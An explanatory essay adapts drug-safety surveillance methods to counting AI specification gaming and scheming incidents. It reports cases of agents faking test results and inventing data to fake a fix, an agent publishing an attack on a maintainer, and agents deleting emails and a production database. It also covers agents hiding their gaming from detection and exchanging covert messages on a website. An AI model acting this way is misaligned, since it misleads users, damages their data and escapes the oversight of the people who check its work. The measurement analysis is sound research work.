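In 1976 the British drug-safety specialist William Inman proposed a half-joking list, later known as the "seven deadly sins", of reasons why doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, sorted the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries under an expanded version of his list.

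Ignorance came up in 86% of the studies. This covers not recognising a reaction, not knowing how to report it, and believing that only serious or unexpected reactions need reporting. In the studies where it came up, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason. Lethargy, which includes lack of time and forgetfulness, came up in 85% of studies, and an average of 33% of respondents gave it. Other reasons were complacency (the belief that only safe drugs reach the market), diffidence (the fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion) and indifference (the belief that one case can't add to medical knowledge). A few clinicians hold back cases to publish them themselves.

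These findings come mostly from people who agreed to fill in a survey. In one study only 16% of those approached did so, and none of the 65 studies gave information about the people who didn't respond. People who ignore a questionnaire about reporting probably ignore report forms too, so the surveys may well understate lethargy.

More recent research covers the workplace as well as the individual. Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists*, reviewed 44 studies, all of which found gaps in knowledge or training. Fear of blame, lawsuits or a damaged reputation appeared in 13 of the 18 studies from high-income countries and 17 of the 26 from poorer ones. Lack of access to forms or computers was mainly a problem in poorer countries (16 of 26 studies, against 5 of 18). In both groups, roughly four in ten studies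 found that staff got no feedback or acknowledgement after reporting.

Patients have similar reasons for not reporting. According to *Strengthening pharmacovigilance through patient reporting*, a review of studies, many don't know that a reporting scheme exists. Others aren't sure whether their symptom counts, or fear being blamed for taking the medicine wrongly.

Some underreporting can be prevented. García-Abeijon and colleagues note that workshops and lectures increase reporting, although the increase fades with time. When a campaign starts, the probability that a case is reported therefore rises, and it falls again as people forget the campaign.

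### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

When no thorough count exists, researchers can sometimes estimate the total from two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one list of gaming cases has 120 entries and another has 80, and 16 cases appear on both. The first list contains 16 of the 80 cases on the second, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all the cases that happened, then 120 is 20% of the total, and the total is 600. In general:

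estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries on both

Here the estimated total is 120 × 80 ÷ 16 = 600 cases. The two lists together hold 184 different cases, so an estimated 416 appear on neither. The estimate is rough because the lists share only 16 cases. A standard formula gives a 95% range of about 360 to 800 for the total, which accounts only for chance variation.

Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues (2001), in *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*, applied the method to an early rotavirus vaccine that caused some infants' bowels to fold in on themselves (the intussusception in the table above). The researchers compared VAERS with the cases that two other studies had found in the same 19 states over the same seven months. They matched infants by birth date, sex, state, vaccination date and date of diagnosis, and found 35 matches among 84 cases. They estimated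 that VAERS had received 47% of cases.

*Using multiple sources to improve and measure case ascertainment*, a review of 59 studies of rare childhood conditions in Britain, states that capture-recapture can estimate the number of unreported cases only when its assumptions hold. Only 6 of the studies used the method. Conditions for these studies were unusually good, but AI collections would break most of the assumptions.

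| Assumption | How AI collections can break it | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other | One curator copies cases from the other | Too low |
| Within a list, every case has the same chance of appearing | Famous cases appear everywhere, obscure ones almost nowhere | Too low |
| Analysts recognise every case that is on both lists | Two people describe the same exploit differently | Too high |
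| Every entry is a real case | Some entries are ordinary mistakes, which seldom appear on both lists | Too high |
| Both lists draw on the same set of events | One covers laboratory experiments, the other covers harms in the news | Too high, or no estimate at all |

Copying between lists can greatly lower the estimate. If the compiler of the second list adds 24 cases from the first, the second list has 104 entries, 40 of them shared. The estimate falls from 600 to 120 × 104 ÷ 40 = 312, although the actual number of cases has not changed. Copying is a realistic worry because Krakovna built most of her first list from existing lists.

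Famous cases have the same effect even if the curators never look at each other's work. Suppose there are 1,000 gaming cases, of which 100 make good stories and 900 don't. Each of two lists includes 80% of the good stories and 10% of the rest, for a total of 170 cases. The lists will share about 73 cases, 64 of them good stories and 9 dull ones. The formula then gives 170 × 170 ÷ 73, or about 396, instead of 1,000. Applying the formula separately to the good stories and the dull cases gives the right answers, 100 and 900. But analysts would have to guess what makes a case likely to spread.

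The opposite error, missing a match, is also easy to make. If the analyst fails to recognise 4 of the 16 shared cases in the first example, the estimate rises from 600 to 800. Birth dates help match records of infants, but a gaming case may have only a screenshot and a model's name. Two lists compiled from different sources, such as AIID and the harvest of posts on X, will share few cases even if few cases exist. Multiplying their sizes and dividing by the small overlap would produce a very large number with little meaning.

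The method is better suited to a narrower job, estimating how many gaming cases two reviewers both miss when they read the same transcripts without conferring. The reviewers could match their cases exactly because they would be looking at the same events. Their misses would still not be independent, because a trick that fools one careful reader will often fool another. The estimate would therefore probably be too low, and the team could treat it as a minimum.

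### A news-based list against a mandatory record

Collisions involving self-driving cars in California are one of the few kinds of AI incident with a thorough count to compare a database against. Companies that test these cars on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and file their mileage every year, or face penalties. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these reports to check how well AIID, the database built mostly from news stories, reflects what happens on the road.

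From January 2019 to February 2025, the period compared, AIID gained between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. AIID's count rose and fell with the state's only weakly, which limits how useful such a short, news-based list can be. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Because reporting and editing take time, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a two-month shift, was 0.199, and none of the shifts gave a statistically significant correlation.

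Abraham and colleagues also tested whether AIID could support a cruder judgment. Public-health agencies often sort an outbreak into phases when they can't trust the exact counts, and the team proposed six phases for AI incidents, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They applied the same rules to each series separately. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, or almost no agreement beyond chance.

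AIID had no incidents in more than half of the months, while the state was recording collisions. A statistical search for turning points found five in the state's series and three in AIID's, two of which coincided with the state's. AIID's series did not show the shifts of early 2020, late 2021 or mid-2023, which Abraham and colleagues link to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of operations by Cruise, one of the main companies.

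The two records don't cover exactly the same kinds of events. AIID's cases appear to include crashes of Teslas under a driver's supervision and a few incidents outside California, while California's record includes minor collisions that no journalist would cover. The paper also gives the overlap as 85 months, though its stated dates span 74, and gives the monthly minimum as zero collisions in one place and at least one in another. Correcting these problems seems unlikely to turn the correlation of 0.123 into a strong one.

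From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly count of incidents in AIID was almost flat, but the count per million miles driven fell by 0.023 each month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, not worsening safety, drove the number of incidents. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If there were no trend, a slope at least that steep would still turn up more than a quarter of the time. Even a significant decline could reflect less reporting instead of safer cars, since journalists may write fewer stories about each crash as the cars become ordinary.

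### What experts can still do with such a list

Abraham and colleagues argue that AIID can still help in judging risk, because people who know the industry can read the incidents and work out what changed, which a formula applied to incident counts can't do.

To show this, Abraham and colleagues set aside the state's data. They removed the Tesla cases, because a human was supervising, and found that most of the rest came from California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mainly on the distance driven. They then had to find when use expanded or shrank, and the text of the reports helped. An incident in February 2016 marks Waymo's arrival on California's roads, one in June 2022 marks Cruise's expansion, and one in October 2023 marks Cruise's exit. They report that this reading recovered two of the most important turning points for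 policy.

This is a sensible use of a list, and analysts of gaming cases could copy part of it. The first report of a coding agent rewriting the tests it had to pass indicates that users had begun to let agents edit tests. A cluster of reports about one product may indicate that a new feature gives agents more freedom.

This is weak evidence, though, that experts can judge risk from AIID. The experts were the researchers themselves, who already knew the history of Waymo and Cruise and had seen the state's figures. A fairer test would give the AIID entries to several people who had not seen those figures and score their assessments. Abraham and colleagues concede that their reading identifies changes in use, not in underlying risk.

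The assumption about safety is also hard to apply to gaming. A company that makes its cars more dangerous soon hears about it from regulators and injured people. A developer can unintentionally make a model more prone to gaming, for instance by training it more heavily on tests that have loopholes, and the test scores will go up. Analysts want the list to show whether the rate of gaming is rising, so they can't start by assuming that it never does.

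Abraham and colleagues' second example, frauds and other incidents involving deepfakes, is closer to gaming because there is no mandatory record of them. They used the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for exposure, and adjusted for public interest with data on Google searches. They found a jump in March 2022 that lasted for the remaining 43 months of data. The result survived many changes to the model's settings, which they treat as a reason to trust it as one input to a diagnosis. But that stability doesn't show that AIID captured a steady share of the incidents, which is the assumption that failed for cars.

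### Successful gaming looks like success

Reports of drug harm are easier to collect than reports of AI gaming because the harm usually makes the patient feel ill. A patient with a rash or a failing liver goes to a doctor, even if neither of them suspects the drug. An AI system that games a task produces what its user hoped for, such as a high score, a passing test or a report that the work is finished, so people have less reason to check the work when the gaming is more successful.

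The closest medical parallel is a drug that slightly raises the risk of something common. If a painkiller causes a few extra heart attacks among elderly patients, their doctors will report very few of them because they look like the heart attacks doctors see every week. Researchers find harms like that by comparing people who took the drug with people who didn't.

Cases of AI gaming reach a collection largely because the gaming was clumsy. Suppose a model games 1,000 tasks in a month. The trick is obvious in 100 of them, and users spot half of those. The result looks fine in the other 900, and users spot 1% of those. Users therefore notice 50 obvious cases and 9 hidden ones. Anyone who studied only those 59 cases would conclude that most gaming is easy to spot, when 90% of it was hidden.

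Now suppose the next version of the model games 2,000 tasks, but more skilfully, so that only 20 of the tricks are obvious. Users will notice 10 obvious cases and about 20 hidden ones. Gaming has doubled, but the number of cases that anyone could report has halved. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. METR's list already includes agents that took steps to avoid detection, and it would not include any agent whose steps worked.

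A drop in reports of gaming may mean that the developer fixed the problem or that the model got better at hiding it. The second explanation does not apply to a drop in reported rashes.

### Cases that people notice and keep to themselves

Even obvious gaming often goes unreported because most of it is a routine bug. A researcher who finds that a simulated robot earns its reward by vibrating on the spot will usually correct the reward, restart training and forget about it. The bug isn't worth a paper and may not be worth even a message to a colleague. This reasoning resembles the belief among clinicians that reporting one more case of a drug reaction can't add anything.

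Embarrassment and confidentiality discourage people from reporting the more interesting cases. A gaming case also exposes a badly designed objective, and the person best placed to report the case is often the one who designed the objective. A company that finds its coding assistant faking test results has commercial reasons to stay silent, and its customers may have signed agreements that forbid them to publish the code involved. Two of the cases on METR's list came from companies that would share them only anonymously. Doctors' fear of blame is probably a fair guide to how much reporting such worries suppress, but nobody has surveyed AI engineers as thoroughly as researchers have surveyed pharmacists.

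Journalists' choice of stories also keeps some cases out of databases. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a Centre for Long-Term Resilience study that gathered nearly 700 cases from X, argues that databases built on news favour incidents that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful, or that have a human story. Most gaming cases are technical incidents in which nobody dies, and these are much less likely to be included.

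Their own method doesn't depend on journalists, but it misses other cases. It collects only posts with an image or a link to a shared chat, so it leaves out cases that users describe only in words. They searched X partly because many people there use AI professionally or take an interest in AI safety. Such people are more likely than most to recognise gaming, and they may also use different tools and do different work with them.

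Some missing cases are only late. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to enter AIID, so the counts for the latest months in such a database are always too low. Epidemiologists correct for this delay by using past data to estimate what share of reports usually arrives within a given time. If 60% of a month's cases have normally arrived by now, 30 cases so far suggest a final total of about 50. This correction can't account for cases that are never reported, because it relies on the delays of reports that eventually arrived.

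## Reports that follow publicity

Reporting probability can also change within days, for example because of publicity. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity rather than by more events. A regulator's warning, a television story, a patients' support group or a lawsuit can trigger it.

Notoriety bias is the error that results from comparing a publicised drug with its rivals. The publicised drug looks worse than a similar one without press coverage. Some writers use the two terms interchangeably.

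Reports can rise without any news coverage, simply because a drug is new. *Adverse event reporting patterns of newly approved drugs in the USA* (2013) describes the Weber effect as a pattern in which reports about a drug increase during its first two years on the market, peak at the end of the second year and then decline. J. Weber described it in the 1980s, using British reports on anti-inflammatory drugs. The usual explanation is that doctors take more trouble to report reactions to an unfamiliar drug. If so, a drug in its second year will look more dangerous than an equally risky one in its tenth.

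### A change of tablet in New Zealand

In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline changed the inactive ingredients of Eltroxin, the only brand of thyroxine that New Zealand's government subsidised. About 70,000 New Zealanders took thyroxine because their thyroid glands no longer made enough of this hormone. The new tablets looked different but contained the same active ingredient.

New Zealand's national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about thyroxine before October 2007, according to bpac, which publishes prescribing advice for the country's doctors. It received 43 more in the eight months before mid-June 2008, when the news media began to cover patients' complaints, and 419 in the next seven weeks, a rise from about one a week to about 60. The total had passed 800 by 6 September, according to RNZ's *Alternative urged to current thyroid treatment* (2008). The centre received 492 reports in September,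 but the monthly number fell to 177 in October and 21 in November, after officials announced that patients would be able to switch to another brand.

The tablets probably explain little of this. Tests commissioned by New Zealand's medicines regulator found that the new tablets contained the listed ingredients and delivered thyroxine as the old ones had. Other countries that used the same formulation saw a small increase in reports or none. Within New Zealand, reports were more common where news coverage was heavier. Auckland, where the media paid the story little attention, has about 31% of the population but produced 16% of the reports. Three regions where local newspapers covered the story heavily have 22% of the population and produced 41% of the reports, about 3.6 times as many per head as Auckland.

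In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared reports from the month before each of three television stories with reports from the month after. The median number of reports a day rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story and from 6 to 18.5 after the second. It rose from 12 to 15.5 after the third, which could have been due to chance. The second story increased reports only of the symptoms it had mentioned.

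Publicity may have produced some of the symptoms as well as the reports. People who expect a tablet to make them ill sometimes feel ill after taking it, which doctors call the nocebo effect. In that case symptoms really did become more common, though the tablet's chemistry did not cause the increase. Publicity could also increase cheating by AI agents if users read about an agent that cheats and then try to make their own agents do it.

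*Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety* (Dew, Gardner and colleagues, 2018) argues instead that the coverage improved safety monitoring, because it prompted patients to report adverse reactions, which they rarely do. The two interpretations differ on how many of the symptoms came from the tablets. On either view, people became much more willing to report in mid-June 2008, when many had already been taking the new tablets for months, so the increase in reports can't measure an increase in harm.

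A similar wave followed in France in 2017, when the maker of Levothyrox, another thyroxine brand, changed the drug's inactive ingredients. French patients reported about 32,000 side effects that year, 42% of all that the authorities collected, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Most of the patients' reports concerned the new formula, which had received wide media coverage.

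### How often warnings have this effect

Most safety warnings get far less attention than these scares did. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, looked for the effect in FAERS, the FDA's drug database, after alerts on 100 drugs. They compared how many reports named each drug as the main suspect in the two quarters before its alert and the two quarters after it, then repeated the comparison with four quarters on each side.

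Reports about a drug can rise without any alert, for example because more people take it. To estimate how much the numbers would have changed anyway, Hoffman and colleagues set a "sham alert" five quarters before the real one for each of the 43 drugs with a long enough record, and made the same comparison around that date. They also did this for 61 pairs, each made up of a drug and the specific harm named in its alert.

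| | Period on each side | Reports rose by at least 50%: real alerts | Reports rose by at least 50%: sham alerts | Median change: real alerts | Median change: sham alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports on the drug (43 drugs) | Two quarters | 7 | 7 | +1% | +9% |
| All reports on the drug (43 drugs) | Four quarters | 12 | 12 | +5% | +30% |
| Reports of the named harm (61 pairs) | Two quarters | 10 | 14 | −3% | 0% |
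| Reports of the named harm (61 pairs) | Four quarters | 17 | 33 | −4.8% | +59.3% |

By this measure, reports rose no more after real alerts than after arbitrary dates. They rose after 21 of 43 real alerts and 25 of 43 sham ones, though the wording of the paper's abstract suggests that these counts are out of 100.

The bottom row shows a weakness in the sham alerts. Hoffman and colleagues placed them five quarters before the real ones, so the four quarters after a sham alert are the year just before the real alert. Regulators often issue an alert because reports of a harm have been piling up, so that year is likely to contain the rise that prompted the alert. The year after a real alert will look quiet by comparison, even if the alert did stimulate some reports.

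Hoffman and colleagues also had no figures on prescriptions. If an alert made doctors prescribe a drug 30% less often but made them 43% more likely to report the harm, the number of reports would stay the same (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). They had no data on media coverage either, so their sample mixes widely publicised alerts with alerts that hardly anyone read. AdverseEvents, Inc., which funded the study and employed four of the five authors, had built a platform for analysing FAERS data, so it had an interest in showing that the data are reliable.

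The study does show that alerts don't routinely set off large waves of reports, but its supplementary material lists exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues found that reports of the harm named in the alert rose sharply for some drugs, mostly when the harm was to the heart or blood vessels. Earlier researchers also found the effect in individual cases. FDA researchers, for example, found a large increase in reports of muscle breakdown from statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, after an alert about one of them. Researchers probably choose to study a drug when a rise is already visible, so these cases can't show how common the effect is.

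The Weber effect also turned out to be weaker than many people assume. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) tested it on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System*. According to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds keep a steady pace*, reports rose quarter by quarter at first, but the steep decline expected under the Weber effect did not appear. The same company's staff worked on the 2014 study too.

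An analyst of gaming cases should still check for something like the Weber effect. Users tend to test a new AI model hard in its first weeks and post whatever surprises them. A model may also be replaced within months, so its whole record can come from the period when people were most curious about it. The drug evidence is mixed, so analysts shouldn't assume the effect occurs, but they can easily check for it by comparing models at the same number of weeks after release.

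### Old cases that publicity brings to light

Publicity has already affected collections of AI cases. After Krakovna's list of gaming examples drew attention online, it received a number of new submissions. Many of the submitters had presumably known about their cases for some time but had never heard of the list. The submissions therefore show that more people knew where to send a case, but they can't be used to tell whether gaming had become more common that month.

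In September 2026 a news report described AI agents that had been using an abandoned website to exchange messages. Volunteers then looked for others and soon claimed to have found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Much of this has no independent confirmation. The agents' posts were there before anyone looked, so a chart of known sites would rise steeply in the week of the news report even if the agents had done nothing new that week.

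In both examples, publicity led people to report a backlog of old cases. Once the backlog is cleared, the number of new reports falls, and someone who missed the publicity might mistake the fall for an improvement in the systems.

### Nearly 700 incidents on X

The most ambitious attempt to follow AI misbehaviour through user posts is Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of posts on X. They looked for what they call scheming-related incidents, in which an AI system acts against its user's intentions, conceals what it is doing, or both. Some of these incidents involve gaming. In one, a coding agent kept claiming to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the repair appear to work.

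The researchers collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, include either one of more than 1,000 terms for misbehaviour (such as "cheat" or "reward hacking") or a word for alarm, and contain an image or a link to a shared chat. This gave 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9.

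A score of 0 means the post is unrelated to the subject, and 1 covers ordinary errors and jailbreaks. A claim without evidence scores 2. Posts that score 3 or 4 have some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible. A post must score at least 5 to count. At that level, a transcript or screenshot clearly shows the behaviour and an innocent explanation is less likely, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. Scores of 7 and above require evidence that would concern a sceptical expert.

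The model gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues grouped posts that described the same event and were left with 698 incidents. Of these, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer maintainer of a popular software project rejected an agent's code, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him.

To check the scoring, two human experts scored 52 posts. They agreed with each other at 0.70 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, the best of nine models tested. That agreement is respectable, but the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about 1 in 200 of the screened posts scored 5 or more. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 1 ordinary post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 posts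 that scored 5 or more would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts would almost certainly miss an error that rare.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their data with reports to Britain's Yellow Card scheme. They argue that those reports are valuable in aggregate even though nobody can fully verify every one. The comparison is fair if the aim is to find behaviours worth investigating, but it doesn't help with trends, which spontaneous reports can't establish by themselves either. Unlike a patient reporting to a regulator, a person who posts on X also writes for an audience and may gain followers from a dramatic case.

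### Whether the rise was publicity

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found an increase over time when they compared the first 32 days with the last 32, using two broader counts as baselines.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

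The difference between 65 and 319 is far too large to be due to chance. Scoring errors are also an unlikely explanation. If the model wrongly counted a constant share of ordinary posts as incidents, these false incidents would have risen only 1.7 times, in line with the screened posts, and made the true increase look smaller.

The baselines do rule out some explanations. If people on X had begun to post more, or to complain more about AI in general, the number of negative posts should have risen about as fast as the number of incidents, but it did not.

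The number of negative posts about AI can't rule out an effect of publicity about this particular kind of misbehaviour, because the posts cover every sort of complaint and a viral story about an agent that deletes files might hardly change their number. In New Zealand, the second television story increased reports of only the symptoms it mentioned. A story about agents could likewise lead people to check their own agents' logs and post what they found, while other complaints continued as before.

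Such stories spread during the study. The agent's attack on the maintainer spread between 12 and 15 February, at the start of the last 32 days. Another story, about an agent that deleted a user's emails, accounts for 112 of the 895 posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted those posts as one incident, which removes the retellings but would not remove an unrelated case that somebody posted because they had read the story.

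The screened posts are a closer match because they all at least resemble reports of misbehaviour. But they include both reports of incidents and the discussion that incidents provoke. If agents did misbehave more, the number of screened posts would also rise, and dividing by it would hide part of the increase. This baseline could make the estimated increase too high or too low.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts. It estimated that incidents grew by about 47% a month without the baselines and about 27% a month with both included (a coefficient of 0.008 a day over 30 days). The remaining growth was still statistically significant. The model fits a smooth curve through the whole period, so it wouldn't show whether incidents jumped after particular stories.

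Wider use of agents is at least as good an explanation as publicity. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, came out during the study period, as did several models built for long coding tasks. If people gave agents three times as many tasks and were 1.6 times as likely to post about a given incident, the number of reported incidents would rise about 4.8 times even if agents misbehaved just as often per task as before. Neither baseline measures the use of agents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their method cannot reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme. That is a safer claim than their suggestion elsewhere in the paper that the data can indicate whether such behaviour is becoming more or less prevalent.

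Their data may allow a better comparison, because the scoring model also recorded which product each post was about and whether the post described an ordinary error. Analysts could compare the growth of incidents with the growth of ordinary errors by the same coding agents, again using only posts with a transcript. If more use of agents caused the rise, both should have grown at a similar rate. If incidents grew much faster, the remaining explanations would be a change in the agents or publicity about this type of misbehaviour in particular.

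### Separating publicity from events

The simplest precaution is to record the date of each event as well as the date of the report. Suppose a list that usually receives 10 cases a month receives 100 in the month after a newspaper article. If 70 of them describe events from earlier years, most of the surge is backlog, and sorting by event date counts those cases in the years they happened. Event dates can't show whether the other 30 reflect more events or more reporting, because publicity also makes people more likely to report recent events.

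The study of X bases its daily counts on the date of the post, not the date of the event, which can put incidents in the wrong period. An incident it dates to October 2025, in which a coding tool deleted a company's production database, seems to be the same event that *Fortune* covered in July, before the study period began. The study also counts a later post about the deletion as a separate incident in December. A few errors like these can't produce a fivefold rise, but they could create a trend in a smaller collection.

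When the date of the publicity is known, analysts can use an interrupted time series. They fit a trend to the reports from before the story and then estimate how far the later reports depart from it:

reports on day t = a + b × t + c × after + d × (days since the story) × after

Here "after" is 0 before the story and 1 from then on, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in the trend. A jump that fades within a few weeks looks like an effect of publicity. A lasting jump could mean the events became more common or that people formed a habit of reporting them.

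*The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* applied the method to an antidepressant in New Zealand. About 45,000 patients had switched to a new generic version in 2017, and the media covered some patients' complaints in 2018. The paper estimated that reports jumped by about 73 after television stories, an increase that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and that television had about three times the effect of print.

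The method needs enough reports from before and after the story, and nothing else important can change in between. The second condition is hard to meet for AI. Companies released new models every few weeks during the study of X, and a release brings new behaviour, more use and more publicity at the same time. Analysts would do better to study stories that break between releases, or reports on models that had not changed.

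When other things do change, analysts can use a comparison event that publicity should affect in the same way but the suspected cause should not, or one that the publicity left out. After warnings about statins, for example, researchers found more reports of the harms named in the warnings but no general increase in reports on those drugs. Publicity about a specific harm would produce this pattern, but so would a real increase in that harm. Comparing shares of reports doesn't solve the problem, because publicity can also distort the reporting odds ratio, a common measure of whether one harm makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports.

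A comparison is more convincing when publicity can't influence the second measure. During one water company's boil-water notice, doctors in the affected areas saw about 25% more patients with stomach infections, but local investigators found no laboratory-confirmed cases linked to the water. News coverage can lead more people to see a doctor without affecting whether a laboratory sample contains a parasite. For AI, the counterpart would be a fixed set of tasks that researchers run on each model, whatever is in the news.

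Attention data are useful when there is no single story to date. The deepfake study by Abraham and colleagues adjusted for attention, measured by monthly Google searches, with a regression of this form:

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × attention + change over time

The model measures exposure as the total number of GitHub "stars" (users' bookmarks) for eight popular deepfake programs, with the weight of each star halved every two years. It estimates b, the strength of the link between attention and reports, and attributes the part of the change explained by that link to publicity. In an invented example, incidents per user triple in a year while searches double. If reports have usually risen by 50% when searches doubled, publicity accounts for a factor of 1.5 and leaves a factor of 2 to explain.

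Abraham and colleagues made no such adjustment for self-driving cars because they assumed that media spikes after a crash are brief and don't systematically bias reporting. AIID's poor match with California's collision records is a reason to test that assumption.

The method's weakness is that incidents also cause attention. People search for "deepfake" because a deepfake has just defrauded somebody. If more frauds lead to more searches, the model will attribute part of the real increase in fraud to publicity and remove it. An index based on something that gaming cases don't influence, such as the number of journalists who cover technology, would avoid this, but it would be a poorer measure of how willing AI users are to post a screenshot.

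## Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators compare reports within a single database, which they can do without knowing how many people took each drug. If liver injury makes up 3% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all the others, that drug deserves a closer look. Specialists call this excess "disproportionality."

According to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024), Bruno Stricker published the first attempt at disproportionality analysis in 1992. He studied reports of serum sickness, an immune reaction, in people who had taken the antibiotic cefaclor. The method is appealing for gaming cases because outsiders can read the reports but rarely know how many tasks a model attempted.

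### The two-by-two table

Analysts sort every report by whether it concerns the drug of interest and whether it concerns the event of interest. The table shows the result for an invented database of 100,000 reports.

| | Liver injury | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 (a) | 970 (b) | 1,000 |
| Other drugs | 990 (c) | 98,010 (d) | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,020 | 98,980 | 100,000 |

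The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of drug X's reports by its share of the other drugs' reports:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 1% = 3

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. For each row, it divides the reports of the event by the reports of everything else:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (30 ÷ 970) ÷ (990 ÷ 98,010) ≈ 3.06

The two ratios are close when the event is a small part of the reports and drift apart when it is a large part.

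The information component (IC) starts from the number of reports that analysts would expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. Liver injury makes up 1.02% of the whole database, so drug X's 1,000 reports should include about 10.2 of them. The IC is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected:

IC = log₂(30 ÷ 10.2) ≈ 1.56

An IC of 0 means the database holds as many reports as expected. Each one-point increase doubles the ratio of actual to expected reports, and a negative value means fewer reports than expected.

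Analysts then need a rule for which ratios to investigate. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) worked with data from Britain's Yellow Card scheme and thought that statistical methods had been under-used on such reports. Their criteria are still among the most common: at least 3 reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from those expected if the drug and event were unrelated. A value above 3.84 turns up by chance less than 5% of the time. Drug X, with 30 reports, a PRR of 3 and a chi-square of about 37, easily meets all three criteria.

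Another common rule flags a pair when the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. The interval for drug X's odds ratio is about 2.1 to 4.4. Either rule can flag many pairs by chance because there are so many to test. A database with 1,000 drugs and 1,000 kinds of event has a million pairs. If no drug caused any event and every pair had enough reports for the formula to work, about 25,000 pairs would still meet the second rule by chance. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, cite a review of 92 drug-safety studies, most of which did not deal adequately with this problem.

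A high ratio is therefore only a reason to read the reports. Cutroneo and colleagues describe how assessors next check whether the reaction is already known, review the individual cases, and only then treat the pattern as a signal.

### Shrinkage for small counts

Ratios based on a few reports are unstable. If analysts expect 0.01 reports of a rare pair and receive one, the ratio is 100, even though that one report could be a mistake. Raising the significance threshold doesn't fix this very well, because significance depends on both the size of an excess and the amount of data. With 10,000 expected reports and 10,500 observed, the excess is highly significant but only 5%. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, argue that significance tests are inadequate for finding patterns that matter in practice.

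Shrinkage pulls unstable ratios towards 1, the value that means no association. The simplest version, which *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of a class of diabetes drugs, sets out, adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

The lower limit of the IC's 95% interval is then approximately

IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2)

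and analysts flag a pair when this limit is above 0. The table applies the formulas to four invented pairs.

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Ratio after shrinkage | IC after shrinkage | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 | 1.56 | −2.23 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 5.8 | 2.54 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.51 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

Adding half a report barely changes the ratios in the bottom two rows, but it cuts the ratio in the top row from 100 to about 3, and the lower limit shows that the data there are compatible with no excess. The row with three reports against an expected 0.1 still passes. The bottom row passes too, although its ratio of about 1.5 would fail the PRR threshold of Evans and colleagues. The pairs that analysts flag therefore depend partly on the method.

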